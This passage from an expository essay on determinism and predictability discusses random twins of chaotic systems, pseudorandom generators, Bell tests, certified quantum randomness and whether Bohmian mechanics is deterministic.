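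A suspicious observer might use a better instrument. Suppose hers now shows the first ten binary digits of x in the doubling map, so she can tell 1,024 small cells apart. Her next reading will repeat the last nine of these digits and add a new one, so the state moves from each cell to one of two cells with equal probability. She can forecast the coarse record of 0s and 1s for nine more ticks, but the tenth is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

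Her improved readings still have a random twin. This theory has only 1,024 possible positions, and at each tick chance alone determines which of two possible positions comes next. A random process in which the probabilities for the next outcome depend only on the present one is called a Markov process. Werndl proved that, for every margin of error, a deterministic system structurally equivalent to a series of independent tosses also has a random twin of this kind. The twin's position stays within the margin of the true one, except in cases whose total probability is also below the margin. A series of independent tosses can't do this at every margin, because precise enough observations will show that the next position depends on the present one.

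### Suppes and Winnie

Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss had established results of this kind for systems in which time runs continuously, such as the billiard table. The random counterpart of the ball stays at each of finitely many positions for a certain time, then jumps to another by chance. Suppes concluded from Ornstein's work that observations can support determinism and its denial equally well, however many anyone makes, so "the choice must transcend experience". He compared the debate to Immanuel Kant's dispute between freedom and universal causation, in which one can seemingly use reason to argue for either side.

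John Winnie objected in 1998 that finer observation favors the deterministic theory over a random one. Each time the observer improves her instrument, she has to replace her random theory with one that has more positions. The deterministic theory already implied that she would find more positions. Winnie thought that a long series of such steps gives an "ample—inductive—reason" to believe the deterministic theory.

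Suppes relies on the fact that, for any given level of precision, some random theory fits. Winnie disagrees because no single one of these theories fits at every level. An observer who could keep improving her instrument without limit would therefore refute each random theory in turn, but never the deterministic one.

A billiard table illustrates Winnie's point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who notes every 30 seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in will get a highly random sequence, but someone who notes ten times a second which two-centimetre square it is in will get one that is far from random. And nobody who watches the ball roll would think that chance was moving it. This is a good reason not to take the random twin seriously for a real billiard table. However, the finer sequence is still somewhat uncertain, because the ball will sometimes be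 too near the edge of a square for the observer to say which square comes next.

Werndl, in *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, accepts Winnie's argument if observation has no limit in principle. She rejects it for the observations that people have made or can make now, and for a world in which precision has a limit. Suppose that the world is random and consists of 2²⁰ positions, about a million, with a coin toss at each tick as before. An observer uses an instrument that distinguishes 4 cells, then one that distinguishes 1,024, then one that distinguishes 32,768. At each stage she needs a finer random theory, as Winnie's argument requires, so she would wrongly conclude that the world is deterministic. She could discover her mistake only by using an instrument that can distinguish more than 2²⁰ positions and finding no more than 2²⁰.

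### Evidence for a wider theory

Werndl argues that even when the best available instruments can't tell a deterministic theory from its random counterpart, evidence can still favour one of them, because a theory can be supported by evidence it doesn't itself predict. Charles Darwin, for example, used the results of pigeon and livestock breeders to support natural selection. Breeding is artificial selection, but the breeders' results support his general account of evolution, which also covers natural selection.

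In the same way, Newton's mechanics implies the deterministic account of the particle between the mirrors. It also implies accounts of many other systems, such as falling bodies and pendulums, which people have tested separately. The theory that the particle jumps between 1,024 positions doesn't follow from any wider theory, and the success of pendulum clocks doesn't support it. So the deterministic account is better supported, although both accounts agree with every measurement of the particle itself.

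This is close to what scientists do, and it explains why nobody proposes a chance-based counterpart to the deterministic theory of billiard balls. But the evidence favours chance if a theory with chance explains many other phenomena and its deterministic rival has no support beyond the record it was made to fit, as is usually true of the hidden tape.

But Werndl's argument makes the answer depend on a wider theory, which may have an equivalent rival of its own. For real particles, that theory is now quantum mechanics, which has both a deterministic version and versions with chance, and Bell tests have not distinguished between them. The argument can rank two theories of a system only when one belongs to a well-confirmed family and the other does not.

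### A short secret key

In all these cases the observer lacked information about the state. With a pseudorandom generator, she may have all the information she needs and still be unable to use it. Such a generator is a fixed rule that stretches a short random string, the key, into a long series of 0s and 1s. If the generator is secure, no test that a computer could finish in a reasonable time can tell the series from coin tosses without the key. Everyday encryption relies on generators designed to work this way.

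Suppose one of these generators controls the lamp and has a key of 256 binary digits. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so the generator can produce at most that many of the 2³⁰⁰ possible records of 300 flashes. Tosses of a real coin would produce one of those records with a probability of at most 1 in 2⁴⁴, or about 1 in 18 trillion. An observer who knew the generator's design could try every key on a record of 300 flashes. If one fitted, she could be almost certain that the lamp was deterministic, and she could predict all its later flashes.

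An ideal predictor could do this at once. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. So for any real observer the lamp is effectively random, although its law is simple and a few minutes of flashes would be enough to determine its entire future.

This also weakens the appeal to simplicity. Once the record is much longer than the generator's program and key combined, the program and key form a far shorter rule than the list of flashes. A scientist would be right to look for the simplest rule that fits, but would have no practical way to find it. Even with unlimited time, no program can find the shortest rule for every record, for reasons connected with the halting problem.

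A simple generator can produce output that looks random. Suppes mentions a cellular automaton that Stephen Wolfram studied, now known as Rule 30. Each cell copies its left neighbour's previous value if the cell and its right neighbour were both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of that value. If the row starts with a single 1 among endless 0s, the middle cell's first twelve values are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. Wolfram found that sequences from this rule pass many tests for randomness, but that doesn't show they would pass every feasible test. In 1991 the cryptographers Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach showed that, with moderate computing power, one can often work back from the rule's output to a secret starting row.

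Anyone who fails to predict a sequence should therefore be slow to call it random, because the failure shows only that her tests found no pattern. If someone gives her the key, or lets her open the lamp and read it, she can predict every flash.

### Which failures can someone diagnose?

Most possible causes of the forecaster's failure can be checked separately by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same.

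| Suspected cause | Check | What she finds if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rough data | Measure more finely and forecast again | The forecast stays accurate for longer |
| Wrong law | Test a rival law on new cases | The rival gets right what the old law missed |
| Too little computing | Finish the calculation afterwards, using only the earlier data | The late answer is right |
| The effect of the forecast | Withhold it, or leave the forecast to a second predictor who stays silent | The silent forecasts come true |
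| An undetermined future | No single check | The other checks fail, and a theory with chance does well on many systems |

A forecaster whose predictions fail can first try getting more precise data. The law often implies how much this should help. In the doubling map, for example, each extra binary digit in the initial measurement extends the forecast by one time step. If forecasts improve as the law implies, the earlier failures came from imprecise data. If they stop improving at some level of precision, either the system has no finer detail to measure or something the forecaster hasn't measured also affects it.

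A wrong law often leaves a pattern in the errors, as Newton's did with the orbit of Mercury. But the absence of a visible pattern proves little, since a pseudorandom number generator is deterministic and its output has none. Recalculating after the event is a cleaner check because it removes only the time limit. If a weather model uses only Monday's data and correctly calculates Tuesday's weather, but doesn't finish until Thursday, the prediction failed because the computer was too slow.

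Self-reference is the easiest cause of failed predictions to recognise, because the errors are so regular. A forecaster who announces her predictions to a device that always does the opposite will be wrong every time, whereas someone guessing coin tosses is wrong about half the time and has less than a one in a million chance of missing twenty in a row. A long, unbroken run of misses is therefore strong evidence that the outcome depends on the forecast. Anyone who heard her forecasts could secretly write down the opposite and always be right.

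In the experiment with the pedal and the red light, the computer made a check of this kind by recording some predictions without changing the light. Scriven's contrarian copies the calculation, so withholding the prediction isn't enough, and the forecaster needs a second predictor with more computing power. A second predictor can also handle a question about the first one's own answer, which the first can't get right even if it withholds that answer.

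*On the Empirical Significance of Pure Determinism* (1978) quotes the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who distinguished whether a predictor inside the system can predict a later state from whether a description of that state follows from the laws and a description of an earlier state. If a second predictor succeeds where the first one failed, that is good evidence that the later state does follow.

Another check is to repeat the starting conditions as closely as possible and see whether the outcome is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites work by Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery showing that a tossed coin lands the same way each time if one controls the starting conditions precisely and keeps out interference. Their result suggests that the randomness of ordinary tosses comes from variation in how the thumb flips the coin. It supports determinism only for coins, at the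 precision they could control. Someone who believes in chance at the level of atoms can accept it, because such tiny effects would usually average out in something as large as a coin.

If repeated starts give different results, the process may be undetermined, or small differences between the starts may have caused the different results, since no two starts are exactly the same. A ball that rolls off Norton's dome for no reason and a ball that rolls off an ordinary hill because of an undetectable nudge would leave the same record. More precise measurements could show that any nudge must have been smaller than some amount, but they could never show that there was none.

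For that reason, nobody can prove from failed predictions that the future is undetermined. The forecaster can show that her data were good enough for every deterministic law she knows, that her calculations finished, and that her forecasts were secret. If a theory with chance then gives the right frequencies for the lamp and many other systems, and no deterministic rival does as well without a tape made to fit the results, she has good reason to think that nothing fixed what the lamp would do at noon. A determinist could still believe in a hidden tape without contradicting any of her records.

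## Do quantum experiments show that the future is open, or only that it is hidden?

Measurements at a single detector can never rule out hidden information that fixes every future result. Measurements at two distant detectors, each with a choice of settings, can rule out one kind of hidden information. Physicists have run this experiment many times with pairs of particles.

### Two switches and a score

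In a Bell test, two experimenters, Alice and Bob, each have a device with a switch that they can set to 0 or 1. In every round, a source between them sends one particle to each device, Alice and Bob choose their settings, and each device shows + or −. In the best experiments, the devices are so far apart and the choices are made so late that light could not carry information about one setting to the other device before it shows its result. The test is named after John Bell, who proved the theorem behind it in 1964.

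After many rounds, Alice and Bob compare their records. For each of the four combinations of settings, they take the fraction of rounds in which their signs matched and subtract the fraction in which they differed. The result, E, is 1 if the signs always match, −1 if they always differ, and 0 if they match half the time. The score is

S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1).

A high score requires the signs to match in three of the combinations and to differ when both switches are at 1.

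Suppose that each pair of particles leaves the source with a list of four signs: what Alice's device will show at 0 and at 1, and what Bob's will show at 0 and at 1. The list + + + + makes the signs match in every combination, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. A higher score would require the signs to match at (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) but differ at (1,1), which is impossible because the first three matches make all four signs the same. The source may change the list from round to round, by a rule or at random, but the average score is still at most 2 because no list scores more than 2.

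Two particles can also be entangled. Quantum theory then allows scores up to 2√2, about 2.828, a limit that *Device-independent Shannon entropy certification* (2025) calls Tsirelson's bound. Pironio, Acín and colleagues (2009), in *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem*, entangled two ytterbium atoms about a metre apart and collected 3,016 rounds in about a month:

| Alice's and Bob's settings | Rounds | Signs matched | E |
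|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 752 | 78.2% | 0.564 |
| 0, 1 | 751 | 80.8% | 0.616 |
| 1, 0 | 707 | 81.2% | 0.624 |
| 1, 1 | 806 | 19.5% | −0.610 |

The score is 0.564 + 0.616 + 0.624 + 0.610 = 2.414. Pironio and colleagues calculated that lists of signs had a probability of at most 0.00077 of scoring this high. The atoms were a metre apart, too close for the speed of light to rule out a signal between them, so the researchers relied on the separate vacuum chambers to prevent one. Later experiments used greater distances and faster switches, and still scored above 2.

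### No forecast without a signal

Bell tests refute the list, on which the sign at each device depends only on that device's own switch and on what the particle brought with it. They don't refute determinism, though people often say they do, because a deterministic rule can score more than 2 if it uses both switches. For example, if Alice's device always shows +, and Bob's shows − when both switches are at 1 and + otherwise, the score is 4. But under this rule, if Bob leaves his switch at 1, he can work out from his sign where Alice has set hers, however far away she is, so Alice could send him messages faster than light.

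Cavalcanti and Wiseman (2009), in *Bell nonlocality, signal locality and unpredictability*, turn this observation into an argument about prediction. They call outcomes deterministic if the complete state of the particles, known or not, fixes them once the settings are chosen. Outcomes are predictable if what somebody could know beforehand fixes them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that before each round a forecaster can say what both devices will show for each of the four combinations of settings.
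2. Suppose that in some round the forecast for one device depends on the other device's switch. Say that, with Bob's switch at 1, his device will show + if Alice chooses 0 and − if she chooses 1. With the forecast in his hand, Bob can set his switch to 1 and read her choice from the sign.
3. If nobody can send signals in this way, the forecast for each device depends only on its own switch. It is then a list of four signs.
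4. Lists of four signs score at most 2.

So if S is above 2 and no signal can pass between the devices, no forecaster can always be right. The argument does not rely on quantum theory. It uses only the recorded signs, the ban on signalling faster than light, and the assumption that the settings are independent of the particles' state. Cavalcanti and Wiseman credit the first correct published proof to Lluis Masanes, Antonio Acín and Nicolas Gisin, who used the word "determinism" for this kind of predictability.

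Keeping the forecast secret does not help the predictor here. In the paradox of predictability, a predictor could be right about a contrarian device that reads slips of paper, as long as the predictor printed nothing. But a machine at Bob's station that told nobody its forecast could still set his switch, read the sign, and determine what Alice had done. This restriction does not apply to an outside predictor that touches no switch.

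Bell disliked resting so much on the idea of a signal because he thought the idea depended on what people can control. He asked whether "people" included chemists, plants or pocket calculators. Cavalcanti and Wiseman answer that it makes sense to speak of a machine knowing or controlling something. That answer is enough here, because the question is about ideal machines.

None of this shows that the signs are undetermined. Cavalcanti and Wiseman point out that a deterministic model can reproduce any set of results if it has enough hidden variables, as the lamp's tape already showed. After a Bell test, the tape can no longer be local, and no one inside the universe can read it. Keeping determinism therefore means accepting hidden causes that nobody could ever know well enough to use. Giving up determinism does not restore locality, because Bell later proved that theories with chance also need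 some connection between the distant devices.

### How good can a guess be?

A forecaster who can't always be right might still be right 99 times in 100. Pironio and colleagues worked out the limit. If quantum theory is correct and the devices score S, a guess at the sign one device will show is right with a probability of at most

½ + ½√(2 − S²/4),

even if the guesser knows the settings in advance. For S = 2.5, S²/4 is 1.5625, which leaves 0.4375 under the root. The root is 0.66, so the limit is 0.83.

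They also found a weaker limit, 3/2 − S/4, that assumes only the ban on signals. It comes from the forecaster's best case, a mixture of two kinds of round. In some rounds the particles carry a list, which scores 2, and the forecaster knows the list. In the rest, imaginary devices produce signs that always meet the conditions for a score of 4, but each sign is equally likely to be + or −, so the forecaster can only guess. If a quarter of the rounds are of the second kind, the score is 2.5 and the forecaster is right in 7 out of 8 rounds.

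| Score S | Best guess, if quantum theory holds | Best guess, if only the ban on signals holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.414 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 2.828 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

When a Bell test reaches the highest score quantum mechanics allows, nobody can predict its outcomes better than by tossing a coin. Someone who accepts Popper's propensities can take this as a fact about the situation itself, while a determinist can take it as a limit on what anyone can find out.

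This gives a way to test a random number generator without opening it. A buyer can't tell from a series of digits whether the maker stored them in the device beforehand, just as an observer can't tell a lamp with a secret key from a coin. But a device that reads its digits from a stored list can't score above 2. From their 3,016 rounds, Pironio and colleagues certified 42 new random bits with 99% confidence.

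The settings in that experiment used 6,032 random bits. Longer runs can produce more randomness than they consume, if Alice and Bob leave the switches alone in most rounds. But some randomness always has to go in, because if they chose their settings by a fixed procedure that the maker knew, the maker could supply devices with answers prepared in advance. A Bell test can therefore turn a little randomness into more, but it can't prove that the world contains any without assuming some at the start.

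### A public source of unpredictable numbers

A service in Boulder, Colorado, now publishes numbers made this way for uses such as lotteries, audits and jury selection. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in June 2025) describes how it works. A laser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology produces entangled photons, which travel through optical fibre to two stations about 110 metres apart, a distance light covers in about 0.37 millionths of a second. While the photons are on their way, a random number generator at each station chooses one of two angles at which to measure their polarisation. Each station records its result before a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach it with the other's choice, and the operators discard any data that fail this timing requirement. One run takes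 about a minute and contains 15 million rounds.

Three parties share the work, so that none of them can control the result:

- the institute runs the Bell test;
- the University of Colorado fixes the method of analysis before the data exist, and then checks that they contain enough unpredictability;
- an independent network called DRAND supplies a random seed, which a program uses to turn the raw, very uneven data into 512 even bits. The university commits itself to the next seed before anyone knows it.

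Each party keeps a public record in which every entry contains a short fingerprint of the entry before it. The parties also copy one another's fingerprints, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to alter everyone's records to hide the change.

In its first 40 days the service completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and software errors caused most of the failures. Kavuri and colleagues put the error, roughly how far the bits can differ from perfect coin tosses, at no more than 2⁻⁶⁴. Their guarantee assumes that no signal travels faster than light, that the settings are independent of the devices, that the clocks and distances are accurate, and that nobody has tampered with the recorders.

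A press text from ICFO, a photonics institute near Barcelona, goes further and says that scientists have proved Einstein wrong about God not playing dice. It quotes Krister Shalm, one of the physicists behind the service, defining true randomness as "something that nothing in the universe can predict in advance". The service's output meets that definition if its assumptions hold. But the definition covers only predictors inside the universe, and events in a deterministic universe can meet it too.

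### Four ways to keep the score

The mathematician John von Neumann offered a proof that no hidden variables could underlie quantum mechanics. According to *Causality, determinism and predictability*, Grete Hermann found the gap in the proof, but physicists largely ignored her for decades. In 1952 David Bohm showed that a hidden-variable theory was possible by constructing one.

*Bohmian mechanics is not deterministic* (Landsman 2022) lists assumptions that together conflict with the results of Bell tests. Each interpretation gives up a different one, except many-worlds, which rejects an unlisted assumption that the listed ones depend on.

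| Interpretation | What it gives up | Why no one inside can forecast the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook (Copenhagen) | The complete state fixes the outcome | Nothing fixes the sign beforehand |
| Bohmian mechanics | Distant switches make no difference | The particles' exact positions stay hidden |
| Many-worlds | Each measurement has one outcome | Both signs occur |
| Superdeterminism | Settings are independent of the particles | The theory has to supply a reason |

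In Bohmian mechanics, a wave spread over space guides each particle. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026) explain in *The Distribution Postulate in Algorithmic Bohmian Mechanics* how this determines the result of measuring spin, a property that makes a particle swerve up or down between suitable magnets. In the simplest case, a particle that starts in the top half of its wave goes up, and one that starts in the bottom half goes down. An outside predictor who knew the starting position would know the result.

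The de Broglie-Bohm theory adds a postulate about how the particles started out, which gives each position the odds that quantum theory assigns to it. The law of motion then preserves those odds. An experimenter who tried to find out which half the particle was in would change its wave, and the next experiment would have the quantum odds for the changed wave. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* explains that Bohmians call this "absolute uncertainty".

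Entangled particles show why positions have to stay hidden in Bohmian mechanics. Suppose the spins of a pair always come out opposite when Alice and Bob measure in the same direction, and both particles are in the top halves of their waves. If Bob measures first, his particle goes up. If Alice has already measured, hers went up and his must go down. If Bob knew both positions, he could tell from his result whether Alice had measured yet, and she could send him messages by measuring or not. Because the results depend on the order of measurement, Bohmian mechanics needs a fact about which measurement came first. This is hard to reconcile with relativity, but nobody can detect that fact as long as the quantum odds hold exactly. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that they did not always hold in the past. Observations might therefore distinguish his version from textbook quantum mechanics,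 but they could not distinguish standard Bohmian mechanics from it.

Many-worlds is deterministic without hidden positions. In textbook quantum mechanics, the quantum state of a closed system evolves deterministically except during measurements. Many-worlds removes this exception by treating the measuring device and the experimenter as part of the closed system. If Alice asked an ideal predictor which sign she would see, it could say only that each would appear in some branch. Even an outside predictor couldn't do better, because there is no further fact to know. The interpretation has difficulty explaining what a probability of 0.83 means when every result happens.

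Every deterministic theory implies that earlier events fixed Alice's choice of setting. Superdeterminism adds that those events also correlated the particles' properties with her choice. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft has proposed a theory of this type. *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020) describes its hidden state as fixing both the settings and the outcomes.

A source whose lists depended on both settings could send a suitable list every time and score 4. The link between settings and particles would have to be just strong enough to give the quantum scores, and it would have to work for any method of choosing settings. Most physicists think this is too much to accept. If such a link were allowed, one could as easily suppose that the coin tosses in a drug trial keep assigning the drug to patients who would have recovered anyway. Sabine Hossenfelder and Tim Palmer, who defended superdeterminism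 in 2020, reply that a link between quantum measurements and their settings need not extend to drug trials. The argument about signals assumes independent settings, so it doesn't apply here, and a superdeterministic theory needs another explanation for why nobody manages to forecast the signs.

### Could a program be choosing the signs?

A lamp that follows a short program with a secret key looks random to any real observer. It would be harder to hide a program behind the results of measurements on two entangled particles. Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, proved that if a program produces those results, the two experimenters could in principle use it to send signals.

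Since S is above 2, at least one device's sign, say Bob's, must depend on the other device's switch in infinitely many rounds. In some rounds Alice and Bob use settings that they agreed beforehand, and Bob uses the results to learn the program. He lists all programs that run within a certain time limit and keeps the first that fits all these results. Each wrong program eventually fails to fit, so after a finite number of mistakes he has one that works. In the other rounds Alice uses her switch to encode a message, and Bob uses his program to find which of his settings will make his sign reveal her setting. The order of the two kinds of round must look random to any program within the time limit, because otherwise the signs might follow one rule while Bob was learning and another during the message. An ordinary computer with more time can generate such an order.

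No one could carry out this test in practice, because Bob never knows when he has found the right program, and the search could take far longer than the age of the universe, as trying every 256-digit key would. But if the ban on signals is an exact law, the hidden mechanism can't be a program whose running time anyone could bound in advance. This argument doesn't rule out Bohmian mechanics, because no program generated the particles' starting positions.

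Landsman argues that this escape costs Bohmian mechanics its determinism. His argument uses a strict definition of randomness for a single endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A sequence is 1-random if no program much shorter than its first N digits can print them, for any N. So 010101… is not 1-random, but almost every sequence of fair coin tosses is. In outline:

1. According to quantum theory, an endless series of fair quantum coin tosses is 1-random with probability one.
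2. In a hidden-variable theory, a hidden state h(n) accompanies toss n, and a law g turns it into the outcome g(h(n)).
3. If a deterministic theory supplied both g and h, it would describe the whole sequence with a formula. But Gregory Chaitin proved that any such theory can settle only finitely many digits of a 1-random sequence.
4. So h has to come from outside the theory, from what Landsman calls a random oracle.

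The third step assumes a stronger form of determinism than Earman's condition, which doesn't require a theory to specify the world's initial state. The doubling map is a counterexample to Landsman's conclusion because it is deterministic, but its record is the binary digits of its starting number, and those digits can be 1-random.

Landsman objects to the reply that random starting conditions explain random results. The universe has only one starting state, he argues, so Bohmians can't treat it both as fixed and as a draw from a range of possibilities. But a single sequence can be 1-random, as he himself stresses, so a single starting state can have a similar property. He thought that Bohmian mechanics lacked such a notion, but Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild have since supplied one in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026). They replace the postulate about the starting odds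 with a law that the actual starting arrangement of all particles is random in this sense. They show that any series of measurements that a program could specify then gives random results with the quantum frequencies.

The restriction to programs is necessary. An experimenter who knew every particle's position could turn the magnets for each one so that it went up, and every recorded result would be +. No program could give her these settings, because no program can produce the positions.

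Landsman's argument excludes a single-outcome world in which both the law and the starting state have finite descriptions and the quantum odds are exact. It does not exclude many-worlds, even if the starting state is simple, because the set of all possible records has a short description although almost no single record does.

These arguments also depend on infinite sequences. Şahin (2021), in *Comments on indeterminism and undecidability*, replies that if time is finite, people will make only finitely many quantum coin tosses, and for any finite record, some program can print it, if only by storing it, as with the lamp. No actual record could test the law Barrett and colleagues propose, because a sequence that begins with a million 0s can still be 1-random if the rest of it is.

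Landsman himself suggests how the universe could still be deterministic. The nearly even odds of an ordinary coin toss are not a law of nature, and he thinks the quantum odds may likewise be an approximation that emerges from a deeper theory, which could be deterministic. Such a theory's predictions would have to differ from those of quantum mechanics somewhere, and a precise enough experiment might detect the difference.
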